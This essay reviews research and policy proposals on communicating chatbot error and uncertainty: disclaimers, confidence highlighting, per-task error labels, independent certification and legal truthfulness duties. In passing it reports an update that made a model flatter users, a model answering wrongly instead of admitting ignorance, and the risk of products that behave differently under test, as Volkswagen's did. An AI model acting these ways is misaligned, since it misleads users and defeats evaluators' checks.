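In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested three ways to help people decide when to rely on a language model's advice. They gave 400 people either logic questions from a law school entrance exam or pictures in which to estimate quantities. Participants answered alone, then saw the model's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw uncertain passages highlighted, and some saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing which advice to follow. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice.

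*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Links to sources worked more reliably, probably because they make an answer easier to check. Only two of the studies examined scepticism itself, so when a warning fails, researchers rarely know whether people ignored it or believed it and still didn't check the answer.

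Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if their conflict of interest stayed secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. People discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have expected the discount, or felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

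The parallel with chatbots is loose, because an error rate isn't a conflict of interest and a model doesn't feel guilt. But the people who market the model might feel freer to exaggerate once a disclaimer is on the screen, and *Walters v. OpenAI* showed that warnings can help in court. Nobody appears to have tested whether companies respond this way. Like the advisers' disclosure, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" also gives people no idea how much to discount what they read.

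A company can reply that the notice is cheap, true and better than silence for someone who has never used a chatbot. But its position may also be a problem, because people may ignore a line at the bottom of the screen and still notice the same doubt in the answer. In the medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues, starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance, even though the researchers had added the phrase at random.

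### Confidence with each answer

A product could use a number, a phrase or coloured highlighting to show how sure the model is of each answer. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, want models to communicate their confidence and recognise when to abstain or defer to someone else. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest hedged wording or confidence scores. Numbers can sound absurd in conversation, though, as in this example from Kalai and colleagues: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

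In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues had people research cars with a search tool built on a language model. When the tool gave wrong information, people often accepted it. In a second experiment, some participants saw possible errors highlighted in colour. They spotted substantially more of the wrong information and made better decisions, while most other measures hardly changed. A company that added such highlighting might therefore lose little customer satisfaction.

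*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, tested two ways of highlighting AI-generated code with 30 programmers. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer was most likely to change helped people finish faster and make more targeted edits. A low probability doesn't always indicate an error, because there may be many good ways to write the same code.

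Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. In a 2020 study of AI-assisted prediction, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that the scores helped people judge when to trust the AI, but their final decisions didn't improve because they often lacked the knowledge to correct its mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues reported a similar result for exam questions. Confidence scores should help most when users can look up a doubtful answer or ask an expert.

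A more serious worry is that a display could make the errors it misses more convincing. Meyer and colleagues warn that people may overtrust a precise number even when the scores are well calibrated on average. In their test of short biographies, one of the five false claims had a confidence score of at least 90%. Asking a model again often didn't expose its mistakes. When the researchers generated three more answers to each trivia question, all three repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight.

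Marking some errors can make unmarked text look more trustworthy than it is. *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. A chatbot that highlights half its errors might similarly make users more likely to believe the other half.

Meyer and colleagues recommend using low confidence as a trigger for outside checking. For example, a product could search the web whenever the model's confidence falls below 80% and show the user a source instead of a score. This avoids some of the problems with displays, but it would miss errors that the model states with high confidence. In 2024 Google offered a related feature in Gemini, a button that searched for web pages relevant to an answer, but it helped only people who already had doubts. Google also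 warned that the feature could make mistakes, such as treating a page as similar to an answer when the page contradicted it.

AI companies have committed in writing to expressing uncertainty. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style because it believes more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and treats needless caveats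 as a fault.

Such documents describe what a company wants, which may not be what its training produces. On the AA-Omniscience test, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. A model that followed the constitution closely would have admitted ignorance more often, even on hard questions.

### Error rates for each kind of task

A company could also publish a capability disclosure, which states what a model does reliably and how often it makes mistakes on particular tasks, such as explaining tax rules or checking drug interactions. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for machine learning models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Ibrahim and colleagues add that the public needs simpler summaries than researchers do. They ask what an accuracy of 85% on the MMLU exam questions would mean to an everyday user.

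Knowing where a system fails seems to help people more than knowing that it can fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) with 225 people, who used AI to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. Short descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses helped them catch its failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. But these were narrow tasks with a fixed set of answers, and a chatbot would need far more descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues consider such targeted information promising, but found no single study that compared riskier and safer topics.

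In 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a "drug facts box", a simple table of a drug's benefits and side effects. In a trial with two heartburn drugs, 68% of people who saw the tables chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual small print from advertisements. People can evidently use figures about a product they can't easily judge themselves, if the figures are brief and easy to compare.

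Car buyers have had comparable figures since the 1970s. The US Environmental Protection Agency specifies how to measure fuel economy, and every new car displays the result on its window. Carmakers run most of the tests themselves, and the agency repeats about 15 to 20% of them. In 2012, after the agency's tests produced lower figures, Hyundai and Kia reduced the ratings of roughly 900,000 cars. The agency has also had to correct its own method. For 2008 models it adopted tests that better reflected fast driving, cold weather and air conditioning, which lowered the average city rating by about 12%.

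The choice of unit also matters. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed in *The MPG Illusion* (2008) that miles per gallon misleads people about fuel savings. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that gets 10 miles per gallon with one that gets 20 saves 500 gallons, but going from 25 to 50 saves only 200. American fuel economy labels now also give gallons per 100 miles. Accuracy percentages cause a similar problem. An improvement from 98% to 99% sounds trivial, but it halves the number of errors, so a chatbot's label should give the number of wrong answers per 100.

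Current disclosures fall short of this. AI companies publish system cards with their major models, but each company chooses its own tests. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave the share of typical answers with a major error, which is unusually close to what a user needs. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA test. Users can't tell from that figure alone whether the model got the other questions wrong or declined to answer them. When Kalai and colleagues ran the original test on the same model, it gave wrong answers to almost all the questions it didn't answer correctly.

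An official test would reduce the legal risk of publishing such figures. A carmaker that reports the EPA estimate doesn't have to prove that every driver will match it, and the FTC's advertising guidance directs carmakers to those estimates. Li and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act already makes online platforms report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for the software that moderates users' posts. No comparable rule covers the answers of a general chatbot.

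Labels can influence sellers even if few users read them, as George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman argue in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014). When the United States required food labels to list trans fats from 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes. An AI company that had to publish its model's error rate on drug interactions would likewise have a reason to lower it, even if only journalists and competitors looked at the figure.

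### A sample label for voting questions

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published enough about its October 2026 test to draft a label for ChatGPT:

> In an outside test in October 2026, about 10 in 100 ChatGPT answers on how to vote in the United States were wrong or out of date. Your election office can confirm dates, polling places and ID rules.

This disclosure is more useful than "ChatGPT can make mistakes" because the user gets a number and learns where to check. It also makes ChatGPT look bad to anyone who doesn't know that Copilot and Claude did worse, so OpenAI would have little reason to publish it alone.

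The label leaves out how serious the errors were. Across all seven products, fewer than half of the errors could have led someone to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. The label also omits the sample size, so it can't give a margin of error. It doesn't cover people who ask in Spanish or whose state changed a rule after the test. The testers typed in popular searches, whereas a voter might describe a complicated situation and leave out an important detail.

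The label also doesn't show whether the wrong answers sounded less certain than the right ones. The same error rate would be more dangerous if ChatGPT had stated all 10 wrong answers plainly than if it had hedged most of them, because a user could have caught many of the hedged errors. A better label would give two error rates, one for all answers and one for answers without a hedge, but testers rarely publish the second.

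### Outside tests before the claim

American advertisers can rely on their own tests to support a claim. A stricter rule would require an independent laboratory to test the product first. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed bodies that would certify AI systems before release. It also proposed organisations that would test whether released systems could be made to state falsehoods and would then publish the results, much as consumer groups test other products.

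A laboratory needs about 1,800 questions to estimate a model's error rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Separate estimates for 20 kinds of task would take about 36,000 questions, each with a checked answer. The laboratory would also have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their models on them.

Certification assumes that the product on sale is the one the laboratory tested. That assumption failed with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. Chatbots can come to differ from their test results without any fraud, because companies update them constantly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, so a certificate that took a month to issue would have come too late to be useful. Laboratories could partly solve this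 by running automated tests on every update and buying access as ordinary customers, so that the developer wouldn't know which questions came from them.

Evans and colleagues also worry that certifiers who don't know how to evaluate a new kind of system could hold it back. A rule that applied only to advertised claims would mostly avoid this, because a company could still release an untested model but couldn't advertise it as an expert in medicine. Voluntary certification would depend on customers asking for it, and buyers often don't treat a company's silence as bad news. Evans and colleagues suggest that an app store could require certification, so customers wouldn't have to look for it.

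Outside tests also need scoring that doesn't reward guessing, such as the stated penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose. When a test states its penalty, a model can adjust its caution to match. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model, and no single level of caution suits every test. An auditor could also vary the stated penalty and check whether the model's error rate changes as it should, without asking the model for a confidence score.

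Some school and college entrance exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues point out that several Indian entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers, as some American tests once did. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, dropped its penalty in 2016.

Major AI rankings have only begun to change. The Artificial Analysis ranking now gives some weight to avoiding hallucination, but developers can still gain more in it by answering more questions correctly than by hallucinating less.

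### A legal duty to aim at truth

The most demanding proposals would regulate the answers themselves. A year before ChatGPT appeared, Evans and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, warned in *Truthful AI* that developers who train models on feedback such as clicks could produce "optimised falsehoods", perhaps without knowing it. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was a mild case of this, because users' ratings helped produce flattery the company hadn't intended.

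Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is asserting only what one believes, from truthfulness, which is asserting only what is true. They prefer to regulate truthfulness because nobody has a reliable way to tell what a model believes. A rule about honesty could also reward a developer whose model had come to believe convenient falsehoods.

No system is always right, so the proposed standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An evaluator would consider what information the system had and what current technology can do, but not why the system made the statement. A regulator therefore wouldn't have to prove a commercial motive.

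When a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a polling station, the falsehood is probably negligent if the chatbot could have looked up the time on an official website, but probably not if the website itself was wrong. A made-up birthday would usually be negligent too, because a model can often recognise that it is guessing. The standard also covers tone to some extent. Evans and colleagues suggest that a statement more than 50% likely to be true could still be unacceptable if the system expressed much more confidence than was warranted. The acceptable level of error would fall as technology improved.

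The proposal includes adjudicators who would judge answers that people challenge after a system is released. The adjudicators would need records of what the system told people, which could include very private conversations. Evans and colleagues think automated evaluation could reduce this privacy problem.

Their greatest worry is that a government could capture the adjudicators and use them for censorship or propaganda. The dispute over the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy shows that this is realistic. In response, they propose that the rules target only egregious falsehoods, leave systems free to present unconventional theories, and avoid tying later decisions too closely to earlier ones. They also note that such rules suit some subjects better than others. A carmaker could easily have its AI state a car's fuel consumption truthfully, but a health agency that wanted its AI to tell people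 in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne might have had trouble, even though it would have been right.

Wachter and colleagues are more concerned with errors too small for anyone to sue over. They define "careless speech" as output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. One oversimplified answer about history may harm nobody, but millions of such answers could gradually degrade what a society knows. The researchers compare this to environmental damage, which also builds up without any one identifiable victim.

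They searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found only limited ones, mostly for particular professions and public institutions. The most promising precedent was a German case from 2013. A businessman had sued Google because its autocomplete feature suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. Google's software based the suggestions largely on other users' searches, but the Federal Court of Justice decided that people would still expect the suggested terms to have some factual connection to him. Google didn't have to screen suggestions in advance, but it had to act once it learned of a violation. Chatbot users could argue that they have an even stronger expectation of truth, but the case wouldn't cover most careless speech, because it doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

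Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty for companies that provide language models. These companies would have to take steps to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on varied sources, report publicly on how they do this, and involve the public in decisions about contentious subjects. The duty concerns how a company pursues truth, so that no company or government becomes the sole judge of it.

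In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter blamed the present situation largely on incentives, arguing that they focus on limiting liability and "maximising profit, rather than making the technology more truthful". This is a clear account of the commercial explanation, but it rests on argument rather than measurements of what companies reward.

Companies could object that the duty would interfere with their freedom to do business, but Wachter and colleagues argue that European courts already allow such limits when they protect the public. In 2012, for example, the EU's highest court upheld a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible". But a ban on one phrase is much easier to follow than a duty to minimise careless speech. A company could publish reports and hold consultations for years without its models becoming more accurate. Using varied sources could even make answers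 worse on settled questions, where one source is right and the others are wrong.

The duty would be easier to enforce if it included a measurable requirement about confidence. Wachter and colleagues doubt that language models have any internal conception of confidence, but later experiments found that models' probabilities and stated confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones. A regulator could require a company to use these signals and test whether its model hedges more often when its answers are wrong.

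Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the main goal of regulation. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate model seems more authoritative, so people check it less and become more vulnerable to the errors that remain. An accurate answer can also mislead by leaving out other views or flattering the user. They find the same regulatory gap in Europe and the United States. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets accuracy requirements for listed high-risk uses but not for most everyday chatbot advice.

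Whether the paradox makes people worse off depends on how quickly they stop checking. The table assumes that every check catches an error.

| Errors per 100 answers | Share of answers checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 8 | 20% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0% | 2 |

A small gain in accuracy can leave users worse off if they become much less careful, while a large gain helps them even if they stop checking. The few errors that remain after a large gain may do more damage, though, because nobody expects them. Li and colleagues don't measure how checking changes as models improve, so they show that the paradox is possible but not how common it is.

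One set of proposals would have regulators assess how a model affects what people believe, audit the range of views it presents, and study how it behaves over whole conversations. It would also let models make things up in creative work but restrict this in fields such as medicine and law. These measures cover harms that an error rate doesn't capture, but they are harder to turn into a pass-or-fail test for companies. Requiring a model to express doubt on questions it often gets wrong would be a more practical first step, because it addresses misplaced trust directly and outsiders can measure whether the model does it.
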